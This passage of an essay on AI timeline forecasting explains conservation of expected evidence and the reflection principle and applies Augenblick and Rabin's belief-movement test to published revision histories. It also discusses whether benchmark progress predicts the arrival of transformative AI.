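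Each year that passes without AI arriving pushes a forecaster's median later. This works against the argument for shortening timelines now, but it also makes past shortening slightly more impressive. If a forecaster's median was 2040 in 2016 and is still 2040 ten years later, good news about AI progress must have offset that push. For most forecasters the push would be small, because they thought arrival before 2026 was unlikely.

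### Expecting other people to shorten theirs

Much of the talk about predictable revisions concerns other people's forecasts. Conservation of expected evidence applies to your own future probabilities, so it doesn't rule out predicting how someone else's forecast will change. If you give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 while a panel gives it 30%, you might expect the panel to be at 45% in three years. You may think its members know less than you do, or respond too slowly to what they know. Both opinions are coherent, though either could be wrong.

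Your expectation does become a problem if you take your timeline from the panel. Suppose you adopt its 30% as your own, plan to adopt whatever it forecasts in three years, and expect that forecast to average 45%. Then you expect your own probability to rise by 15 points, so you should already be at 45%. Many people base their timelines on surveys or Metaculus, so the argument may apply to more of them than to forecasters who work out their own numbers.

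People can also learn from other forecasters without copying them. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster with a median of about 2047 says they shortened it partly because almost everyone else was shortening theirs, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. This makes sense if the others were responding to evidence. But once you have made this adjustment, one more person making the same revision for the same reasons isn't a reason to shorten your timeline again.

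Correctly predicting how other people will revise their forecasts is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and well calibrated. An overconfident forecaster says 99% on all ten. Nine of the events happen, so on nine questions the crowd moves towards the overconfident forecaster, who appears to have seen the truth first. But that forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, which is worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the one miss worsens the score by more than the nine successes improve it. People with very short timelines in 2020 may have been better forecasters than everyone else, but others later moving towards them doesn't establish that.

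### Forecasters who are inconsistent

Philosophers usually discuss this topic under the name of the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If P is your probability now and pₜ is your probability at a later time t, the principle requires that

P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

If you suppose that you will later give A a probability of x, on that supposition you should give it a probability of x now. Averaging over all the values x could take gives conservation of expected evidence. In 1995 van Fraassen added a weaker version for people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. It requires only that your current opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold.

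Van Fraassen once defended reflection by arguing that a person who violates it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The 1995 paper replaces that argument with a story about a weather forecaster called Piero. On the six o'clock news, Piero announces a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. But under Piero's manual for updating forecasts, the figure will be below 20% by eight in the morning, whatever data come in overnight. The method is faulty even if nobody bets against Piero, because the evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one, and under the manual it is certain to be too high.

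A similar argument appeals to accuracy. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) describes someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 but plans to change it to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the result of an experiment. Since 0.3 is closer than 0.5 to all three, it is already a better choice by the person's own standards. A forecaster is in the same position if they give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 but admit that every course of events they can imagine over the next two years would raise their estimate to 30% or more.

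Few people plan their revisions as explicitly as Piero, so they can be inconsistent without noticing. Carlsmith thinks the usual cause is a difference between what people accept in the abstract and how they react when they see something. The essay is about the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the arithmetic is the same for timelines. Writing when GPT-4 was new, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Asked in advance, this person says the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. But if they actually met such a system, they would be frightened and say 50%. Using that reaction, their probability today should be

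0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person thinks that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe comes would be worth $20. They would therefore agree in advance to sell the ticket for $30 in that case. But once GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they value the ticket at $50.

Carlsmith made this kind of mistake. Carlsmith's 2021 report gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Dividing the first number by the second implies a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. But when Carlsmith imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, 8% seemed far too low.

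Forecasters can run the same check on a timeline. They can pick a development they consider likely, such as AI completing month-long software projects by the end of next year, and ask what probability they would give to arrival by 2035 if it happened and if it didn't. Suppose someone thinks the development is 80% likely, and would give 40% if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The weighted average is 36%. If they currently say 25%, they have probably accepted the trend in AI progress without working out what it implies.

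The check exposes an inconsistency, but they still have to decide which number to change. They could raise the 25% to 36%, or they could decide that the development would deserve a smaller reaction than they first imagined, because AI systems have passed many impressive tests without transforming the economy. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes react surprisingly little to an achievement they had expected to frighten them. In some of these cases, the achievement was weaker evidence than they had thought.

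### When a future opinion is not worth copying

All of this assumes that your later opinion will be better than your current one. Readers of *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you* pointed out that it may not be. If someone is about to put you into a machine that will make you believe the moon is made of green cheese, you shouldn't start believing it now. If you expect to forget your new password by next week, you shouldn't become unsure of it today.

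Because of such cases, *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the reflection principle implausible as a general requirement. *Superconditioning* (2024) observes that in many of the problem cases, beliefs can change for reasons other than new evidence. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proposes that you should obey reflection only if you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence. *Diachronic Dutch Books* explains that, in Briggs's terms, a person who suspects that they will forget things or reason badly, but has not yet done so, is self-doubting rather than incoherent.

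Few people have the certainty that Briggs requires, and AI forecasters have particular reasons for doubt. Suppose a researcher who tends to pick up colleagues' opinions is about to join an AI company where nearly everyone expects transformative AI within three years. The researcher predicts having a much shorter timeline by next summer. Some of that change would come from learning what the company's systems can do, and the researcher should allow for that part now. The part that would come from wanting to fit in is more like the effect of the brainwashing machine.

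Van Fraassen resists making exceptions for cases like this. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him want to steer towards the rocks. Van Fraassen argues that a person whose mind has stopped working properly no longer has opinions in the relevant sense, so the principle does not apply to them. He thinks everyone else should commit to changing their minds only for good reasons. In one of his examples, a scientist learns that lacking some nutrient makes people believe in materialism, and that their own diet will lack it for five years. The scientist should resolve to treat any new sympathy for materialism with suspicion, rather than predict that they will become a materialist. The researcher joining the AI company could do the same, and would then no longer expect the groundless part of the change.

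Carlsmith generally trusts a future self about AI, since that self will have seen more of what happened. By contrast, someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and should not raise their estimate in advance. If you would defer to your future self for having a shorter AI timeline, you should also be ready to defer if they have a longer one.

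### What a run of shortening can show

If you expect your probability to rise or fall on average, and you trust your reasons for expecting that, you should revise it today. This argument applies whether your timeline has never moved or you have shortened it five times, and it doesn't show that past revisions are a reason to expect more. If you have responded correctly to each piece of news so far, your expected change is zero, even if every revision went the same way.

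Coherent forecasters will sometimes revise their forecasts in the same direction many times in a row. Suppose that in 2020 a well-calibrated forecaster gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. If it does arrive by then, their probability has to rise from 10% to 100%, probably in several steps. That should happen with one in ten such forecasts, and when it does, people will see careful forecasters shorten their timelines year after year.

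A reader of Carlsmith's essay mentioned a similar debate in macroeconomics. Charts of past interest-rate forecasts seem to show financial markets making the same revision repeatedly, a pattern the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have examined in detail. The reader's explanation is that the underlying process changes slowly and people have to learn about it as they go, so they can be wrong in the same direction for years while making reasonable use of what they know. The pattern is obvious in hindsight, but at the time nobody knew which way the process was drifting.

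Counting revisions also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose ten forecasters on unrelated questions all start at 50%, each with an 80% chance of rising to 55% and a 20% chance of falling to 30%. In a typical year, eight of them rise by five points and two fall by 20. The rises and falls each total 40 points, so they cancel out, but counting eight rises against two falls would suggest a bias. A fair test has to measure the size of the revisions as well as their direction.

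Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that real forecasters are not ideal reasoners. If you keep revising your timelines in the same direction, you may be responding too weakly to news about AI, and you should correct a bias once you discover it. The argument then no longer relies on coherence alone, because it treats your past revisions as evidence about how well you forecast. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising those revisions would be if you had no bias.

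To see how this works, suppose you start with a 20% suspicion that you respond too weakly. Suppose also that an unbiased forecaster in your position would revise towards earlier dates 60% of the time, while a sluggish one would do so 90% of the time. After six revisions in a row towards earlier dates, each prompted by separate news, the odds that you are sluggish are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.6)⁶ ≈ 2.8

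That is a probability of about 74%. But if all six revisions came from one underlying surprise, they provide little more evidence than a single revision, which raises the probability only to 27%.

Some forecasters may update too slowly, but Lewis guesses that less able ones more often react too strongly to recent information. Cotra's rapid revision of the time-horizon forecast in early 2026 may be an example of overreaction. If someone has shortened their timeline too much after each new release, a long run of shortening is a reason to lengthen it. Telling the two faults apart requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes, or checking whether published timelines have moved in a predictable direction.

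If you find that you have been sluggish, coherence explains why you should act on it immediately. You now expect your old method to produce forecasts that are too late, so continuing to report its results would be like Piero announcing 50% every evening. Van Fraassen mentions people who forecast rain from the pain of their chilblains. When their chilblains get worse, they learn to predict rain only when the pain is stronger than it used to be, rather than waiting for each forecast to fail before adjusting the next.

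Such a correction should move your probability only to the average of what you now expect it to be later. Carlsmith warns against taking "just update all the way" to mean going from 95% to certainty. After the correction, your expected change is zero again.

People also shouldn't keep an old forecast just to appear consistent. Carlsmith more than doubled the 5% estimate soon after publishing it. By the 1/x rule, an increase that large should have seemed less than 50% likely in advance, and Carlsmith isn't sure there was enough new evidence to justify it. The first estimate may simply have been wrong, and Carlsmith writes that in that case it is best to "just say oops".

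## Whether published timelines have moved in a predictable direction

Most published timelines have shortened since 2018, but many lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again starting that December. The table below collects the main revision histories. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the longest two, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, through their old public statements. The Metaculus dates come from the site's questions about general AI and from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey that reviews earlier forecasts.

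| Forecaster and event | Median date (when they gave it) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) | Flat, then earlier |
| AI researchers, full automation of labour | About 2136 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) | Later, then earlier |
| AI researchers, a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2050 (2023), about 2054 (December 2024) | Later |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2055 (January 2022), April 2030 (February 2025), June 2033 (October 2025), April 2030 (late 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |
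| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2050 (early 2020), December 2026 (December 2024), May 2027 (July 2025), October 2027 (October 2025) | Earlier, then later |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2070 (2018), 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (November 2020), 2029 (August 2021), 2027 (December 2022), 2028 (February 2025), end of 2029 (August 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), about mid-2029 (April 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |
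| Lifland, AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (July 2022), 2038 (January 2024), 2035 (mid-2024), 2032 (December 2024), 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July 2025), 2035 (November 2025), about mid-2033 (April 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) | Earlier |
| Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April 2026), January 2030 (August 2026) | Earlier |
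| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) | Earlier |
| Dwarkesh Patel, AI as good as the best experts in every field | At least "the better part of a decade" away (earlier in 2026), by 2030 (November 2026) | Earlier |
| 264 LEAP members, AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale | Experts 7.86, superforecasters 7.50 (summer 2025); experts 8.06, superforecasters 7.89 (spring 2026) | Greater impact |

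### Researcher surveys

The researchers' date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, but AI Impacts found that it moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. (*Futures with Digital Minds* gives 2050 for the 2022 round, but it also reports a 13-year shift to 2047, which implies a 2022 date of 2060.) The date for full automation moved about 28 years later from 2016 to 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Someone who used the 2016 and 2022 rounds to predict the 2023 results would have wrongly expected little change for HLMI and a later date for full automation.

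An older poll makes the direction even less clear. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a short version of which appeared in 2014, reports a median expert estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. If the series starts with this poll, experts' dates moved later before they moved earlier. But the poll used different respondents and a different definition, so its result doesn't belong in the same series as Grace's.

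In July 2025, Grace said the results of the December 2024 round should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* The table's only entry from that round is the mathematics problem, whose date moved about four years in the wrong direction.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 4 April 2030. By October it was June 2033. After the AI Futures Project's announcement of 10 November 2026, it was 15 April 2030. Comparing only the first and last of these dates would show a change of 11 days in 21 months and miss the shift of about three years in between.

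The site's easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is about a single system that can do several things most graduates find easy. Between December 2024 and October 2025, its median forecast moved ten months later, so the expected wait stayed at about two years. Some of that shift came from time passing without the event.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how sentiment reversed while Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened. In October 2025 people found AI agents too unreliable to use, and GPT-5 had disappointed the public although it was on trend. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over December tens of thousands of programmers discovered that it could finish substantial projects on its own.

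Wiblin also points out that measured progress was steadier than the forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and continued at that rate while forecasts shifted. This suggests that forecasters overreacted at least once, by lengthening their timelines too much in 2025 or shortening them too much afterwards. The evidence isn't conclusive, because steady progress gave anyone who had feared a stall a good reason to shorten their timelines, and benchmarks may have missed the improvement that made agents useful.

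The AI Futures Project's revisions had more specific causes. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025 after hearing an argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. In July, Lifland pushed his forecast back two years, partly after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model, a reason unrelated to AI progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought their dates forward about a year and a half. They now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Claude Opus 4.6 had also steepened the time horizon trend, so it affected the forecast in two ways.

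Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions do come in runs. The table contains ten revisions by Kokotajlo, including those of August and November 2026. Someone who guessed that each would go the same way as the previous one would have been right seven times out of nine, and the same is true of Lifland. This is the best sign of predictability in the records, but it is weak. Coin flips would do at least as well about 9% of the time, and the two forecasters work together, so their histories are not independent. The table also leaves out periods when nothing changed. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, and anyone who predicted further shortening during that time would have been wrong.

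### The same people asked twice

LEAP has the cleanest comparison, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and again nine months later. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040, rather than when it would arrive, by giving probabilities for levels on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

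The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Most individuals' forecasts changed little. About 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (roughly 29) fell by as much. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The superforecasters' larger rise closed about half of the gap between the two groups, which someone might have predicted from how far the superforecasters had trailed the experts in the 2022 tournament. But two readings give only one revision, and everyone on the panel had seen the same nine months of news.

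### The revisions of November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland and their other colleagues expected it later. By 10 November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They based this on METR's report on Anthropic and on several simple extrapolations that gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations used measures such as employees' estimates of their own productivity and the share of research tasks that AI had automated.

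Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and attributed the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. Wiblin names Patel's interviews about what AI still lacked as a major source of the pessimism of October 2025.

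In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these revisions but was annoyed that they came late. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving internally, so he did not see why people needed METR to confirm it.

That complaint is fair for anyone who believed the companies and still waited to revise their timelines. It fits Lifland and colleagues less well, because METR's figures implied a much larger speed-up than they had expected. They had misjudged the pace of AI research rather than known it and failed to act. A revision is also easier to call overdue once it has happened, so a dated prediction that a particular group would soon shorten its timeline would be much better evidence that the change was predictable.

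Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Others disagreed about whether superintelligence was close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo put the chance of the same explosion above 50%.

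### Augenblick and Rabin's test

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) introduces a way to test a series of forecast revisions without knowing what the right forecasts would have been. The test applies to the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome, such as arrival by the end of 2035. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

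The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster revises p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A coherent forecaster's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Each later revision also averages zero, so the sum of the revisions does too.

Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so a forecast that starts at 30% should show an average total movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the answer arrives all at once, there is a 30% chance that the forecast jumps to 100%, which adds 0.7² = 0.49, and a 70% chance that it drops to zero, which adds 0.3² = 0.09. These average 0.21. If news first moves the forecast to either 60% or zero, with equal chances, that step adds 0.09 in both cases. A forecast at 60% then has an average of 0.24 still to add, while a forecast at zero stops moving, so the average total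 is 0.09 + 0.24/2 = 0.21.

Forecasters who overreact to news tend to show too much movement, because they keep changing their minds without becoming surer. Those who underreact tend to show too little, because they become sure without having changed their minds much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% too much movement. People who moved a lot on one event also tended to do so on others. If AI forecasters are similar, overreaction is a more likely fault than the slow updating that Mowshowitz complains about.

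### Trying the test on timelines

In February 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus's general AI question gave a 50% chance of arrival by early April 2030. Interpolating between the quartiles published that October gives about 33% for the same deadline, and by late 2026 the probability was back to about 50%. The squares of these two 17-point changes add up to a movement of about 0.06, while uncertainty ended where it began. That is excess movement, but a coherent forecaster's probability will often fall and recover by this much. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3, about 50 times the amount here.

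Half of that example also tested nothing, because when p is 50%, the factor (2p − 1) is zero and movement equals the fall in uncertainty however the forecaster revises p next. People usually publish the date at which their probability is 50%, so their first revision of the probability for that date can't be evidence against them.

A single series of forecasts could in principle fail a test of coherence by moving too much. For a forecast that starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that a coherent forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.5. That equals ten swings of 50 points, far more than anyone in the table has made.

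No single series of forecasts can fail this test by moving too little, which is the fault people most often allege. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who starts with a 50% chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly. If he wins, his probability will have risen from 50% to 100%. In 50 steps of about one point each, the movement (the sum of the squared changes) would be only about 0.005. Observers who updated perfectly would see this half the time. A forecaster who thinks AI progress could stall in any month, and who raises the chance of early arrival a little each month it doesn't, may be in the same position. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at catching a drift towards one particular answer.

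The dates themselves are even less useful. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sequence of expected values, however erratic, cannot show that a forecaster was incoherent unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. A probability that keeps moving between 1% and 99% is suspicious, but the same movement is unremarkable in the expected value of something that could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Arrival dates can be centuries away, so a list such as 2070, 2050, 2030 cannot show incoherence without the forecaster's probability distributions. Medians are even less constrained than expected values.

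A series of timelines often also combines forecasts by different people or about different events. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the date for weakly general AI fell from 2050 to January 2026 while the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. In Grace's surveys, 259 people answered the HLMI question in 2016, and 1,714 people from a wider range of conferences answered it in 2023. Newcomers with shorter timelines would produce the same trend even if no earlier forecaster had changed their mind.

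Even Kokotajlo's own forecasts are for several different events. The AI Futures Project inferred the dates of 2070 and 2050 from probabilities of 30% and 40% for human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return", and one of the 2027 forecasts was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. In August 2026, the group decided that its future forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Until then, it had given little thought to whether its forecasts should allow for deliberate slowdowns, and some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts from before and after the decision may therefore not be quite comparable.

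None of these forecasts has resolved yet. A forecast now at 50% will, on average, show another 0.25 of movement before it resolves, more than four times what Metaculus's question showed in 21 months. Reaching a total of 3 would take about 14 resolved forecasts that each started at 30%. Those forecasts would have to be about separate events, so probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2040 would not count separately, because they all depend on when the same event happens.

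Forecasts of nearer milestones would suit the test much better. Metaculus has scored 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI and keeps the forecast history of each. If their initial uncertainty averaged 0.2, total movement would be around 13. Many of the questions are related, and people join and leave them, so it would be best to follow individual forecasters instead of the community median. The result would show whether people update too slowly on AI questions that settle within a year or two, though they might handle news about transformative AI differently.

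## From benchmark errors to the arrival of transformative AI

A forecaster whose benchmark forecasts were too slow still has to decide whether to change their date for transformative AI. In its review of the AI Digest survey for 2025, the AI Futures Project commented that because respondents had been about right on benchmark scores, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. By the same reasoning, people whose benchmark forecasts were too low should expect HLMI sooner than they do. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 had forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it earlier, so accurate benchmark forecasts are compatible with quite different dates.

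### Distance and speed

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI is 20 years away. That estimate combines a view of how much progress remains with a view of how fast AI is progressing:

time = distance ÷ speed

If AI is progressing 1.5 times as fast as the forecaster assumed, the forecast wait of 20 years falls to 20 ÷ 1.5 = 13.3 years. But if AI also has 1.5 times as far to go as the forecaster assumed, the wait is 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 years, and the original date was right.

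When a benchmark result surprises a forecaster, the right correction to their timeline depends on why the forecast was wrong. Say they expected AI to solve a benchmark in six years, with transformative AI following 14 years later, and AI solves the benchmark in four. If they underestimated the speed of AI in general, the 14 years shrink proportionally to 9.3, for a total of 13.3. If the benchmark was just easier than it looked, as many of the MATH problems were, the 14 years don't change and the total is 18. If they had assumed that any system able to solve the benchmark could do a lot of other work, and this one can't, they should add to the 14 years; adding two, for example, brings the total back to 20.

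Correcting a forecast only for the speed of progress can give a badly wrong date, as Grace's 2023 survey shows. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous mathematics problem and 24 years to reach HLMI. AI solved the problem in about three years, nine times as fast as expected. Dividing the 24 years by nine would have put HLMI in mid-2026, but it did not arrive then. The comparison is rough because both forecasts are the midpoints of wide distributions. Still, respondents seem to have misjudged how much progress the problem required, as well as the speed of progress, because they thought AI would need roughly human-level ability at everything before it could solve such a problem.

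Herbert Simon's generation made a similar mistake about chess. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives a current example of the same gap between solving hard problems and doing a job: GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't do his video editor's job.

### Long timelines without slow benchmarks

In its analysis of the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI pointed out that people can have long timelines without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI. Epoch AI called this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that HLMI is decades away.

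Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, still fits that description. Patel reports that in the November 2026 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil predicted that by next year AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation already takes this progress into account, so if both predictions come true, Erdil will have no reason to choose an earlier date.

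So how much people should correct their timelines after a benchmark error depends on why they hold them. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 because they think scores will rise slowly has reason to expect it sooner if scores keep rising quickly. That reason doesn't apply to someone who chose 2050 because they doubt that scores matter, though their doubts could be wrong. This may be one reason short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run views in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

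### Common causes

The case for applying benchmark errors to transformative AI is that AI systems improve at many things for the same reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, which help with nearly everything. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and Patel notes that it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many other fields. GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at practically everything, though it may not be able to edit videos professionally.

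A forecaster who underestimated these methods would probably have underestimated progress on many abilities at once. This explains the Metaculus forecasters' errors better than underestimating computing power does, because they overestimated the growth of the largest training runs and still underestimated benchmark scores.

Revenue also beat the forecasts, so customers have been finding AI more useful than people expected. Chip rental prices support this. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, even though the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Wiblin thinks AI is probably becoming useful faster than companies can add chips. But a lot of this demand comes from programming, which is also the kind of work that benchmarks measure best. High spending on programming tools shows that some benchmark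 progress is useful, but not that AI is improving equally fast at other work.

### Tests closer to real work

Several groups now test AI on work that looks more like a job than an exam. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often agents complete tasks that the company's researchers give them. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The other three rows below use figures that Wiblin collected.

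| Work | Earlier result | Latest result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Each project has a set brief and a finished product |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Researchers choose which tasks to hand over |
| Set tasks from 44 professions (GDPval) | AI did better about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the human answer less than 5% of the time (mid-2026) | People graded the first round, and AI graded the latest |
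| Running a simulated vending machine (Vending-Bench 2) | About $1,000 (mid-2025) | About $10,000 (mid-2026); a good human player might make over $60,000 | The best strategy is odd, and some models avoid ruthless tactics |
| A month of office work from messy files (AA-Briefcase) | — | Everything done about 3% of the time (mid-2026) | Only one round of results |
| Inventing a training method | — | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain (October 2026) | Newer models did better, but already knew the method |

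The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence here that benchmark progress carries over to paid work. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, on projects that were not designed to test AI. Progress is uneven across models, though. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record, but Anthropic's announcement of it lists scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's average covers a similar spread of success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A forecaster who knew only one of these numbers would badly misjudge the other, even though both kinds of task are software work.

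AI has done worse when it has to decide for itself what to work on. Wiblin describes two real businesses that Andon Labs put under AI management. A café in Stockholm began with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 left after two months. A shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The shop's AI handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning. Many cafés run by people fail too, and San Francisco rents are high, so the losses alone do not show how far AI is behind a human manager.

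Wiblin thinks AI is clearly getting better at messy work like this, but nobody has a way to tell whether its performance there is catching up with its performance on clean, well-specified tasks. It isn't obvious what it would mean for AI to improve twice as fast at mathematics as at running a shop. Without a common scale, a forecaster can't use the size of a past forecasting error in mathematics to correct a forecast about running a shop.

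### Why checkable tasks come first

Ryan Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research article that AI benefits in two ways when answers are easy to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, and the model can then test its own work and keep fixing it. Even a system with poor judgement can finish a huge software project this way, because it finds most of its mistakes. When results are hard to check, an early bad decision may spoil all the work that follows.

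Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. Judgement seems to depend mostly on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, a gap in judgement that would close in four years at the overall pace would take eight to twelve years.

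METR's latest tests fit this account. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, but were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models are still improving on tasks that are hard to score, however. Epoch AI similarly found that AI progress had accelerated since 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

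The arrival date of transformative AI depends on whichever necessary ability takes longest to develop. Suppose it requires both solving checkable problems, which a forecaster expects to take 10 years, and managing open-ended work, which they expect to take 20. If AI improves at checkable problems one and a half times as fast as the forecaster expected, it will master them in 6.7 years. The forecaster should still expect transformative AI in 20 years, unless progress on the first ability speeds up progress on the second.

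The economic record also suggests that errors in forecasting benchmarks don't automatically carry over to forecasts of AI's economic effects. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI rather than from the work AI does. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Since businesses need time to reorganise around a new technology, small gains in 2026 are not good evidence against transformative AI in the 2030s. But most forecasters, including many who greatly underestimated benchmark scores, correctly predicted small effects on GDP by now, and there was a similar split in the Metaculus tournament.

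### How long a gap would last

AI can do much worse at real work than on benchmarks, as people who doubt benchmarks often point out, without being far behind in time if it is improving exponentially. In METR's latest report, the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year.

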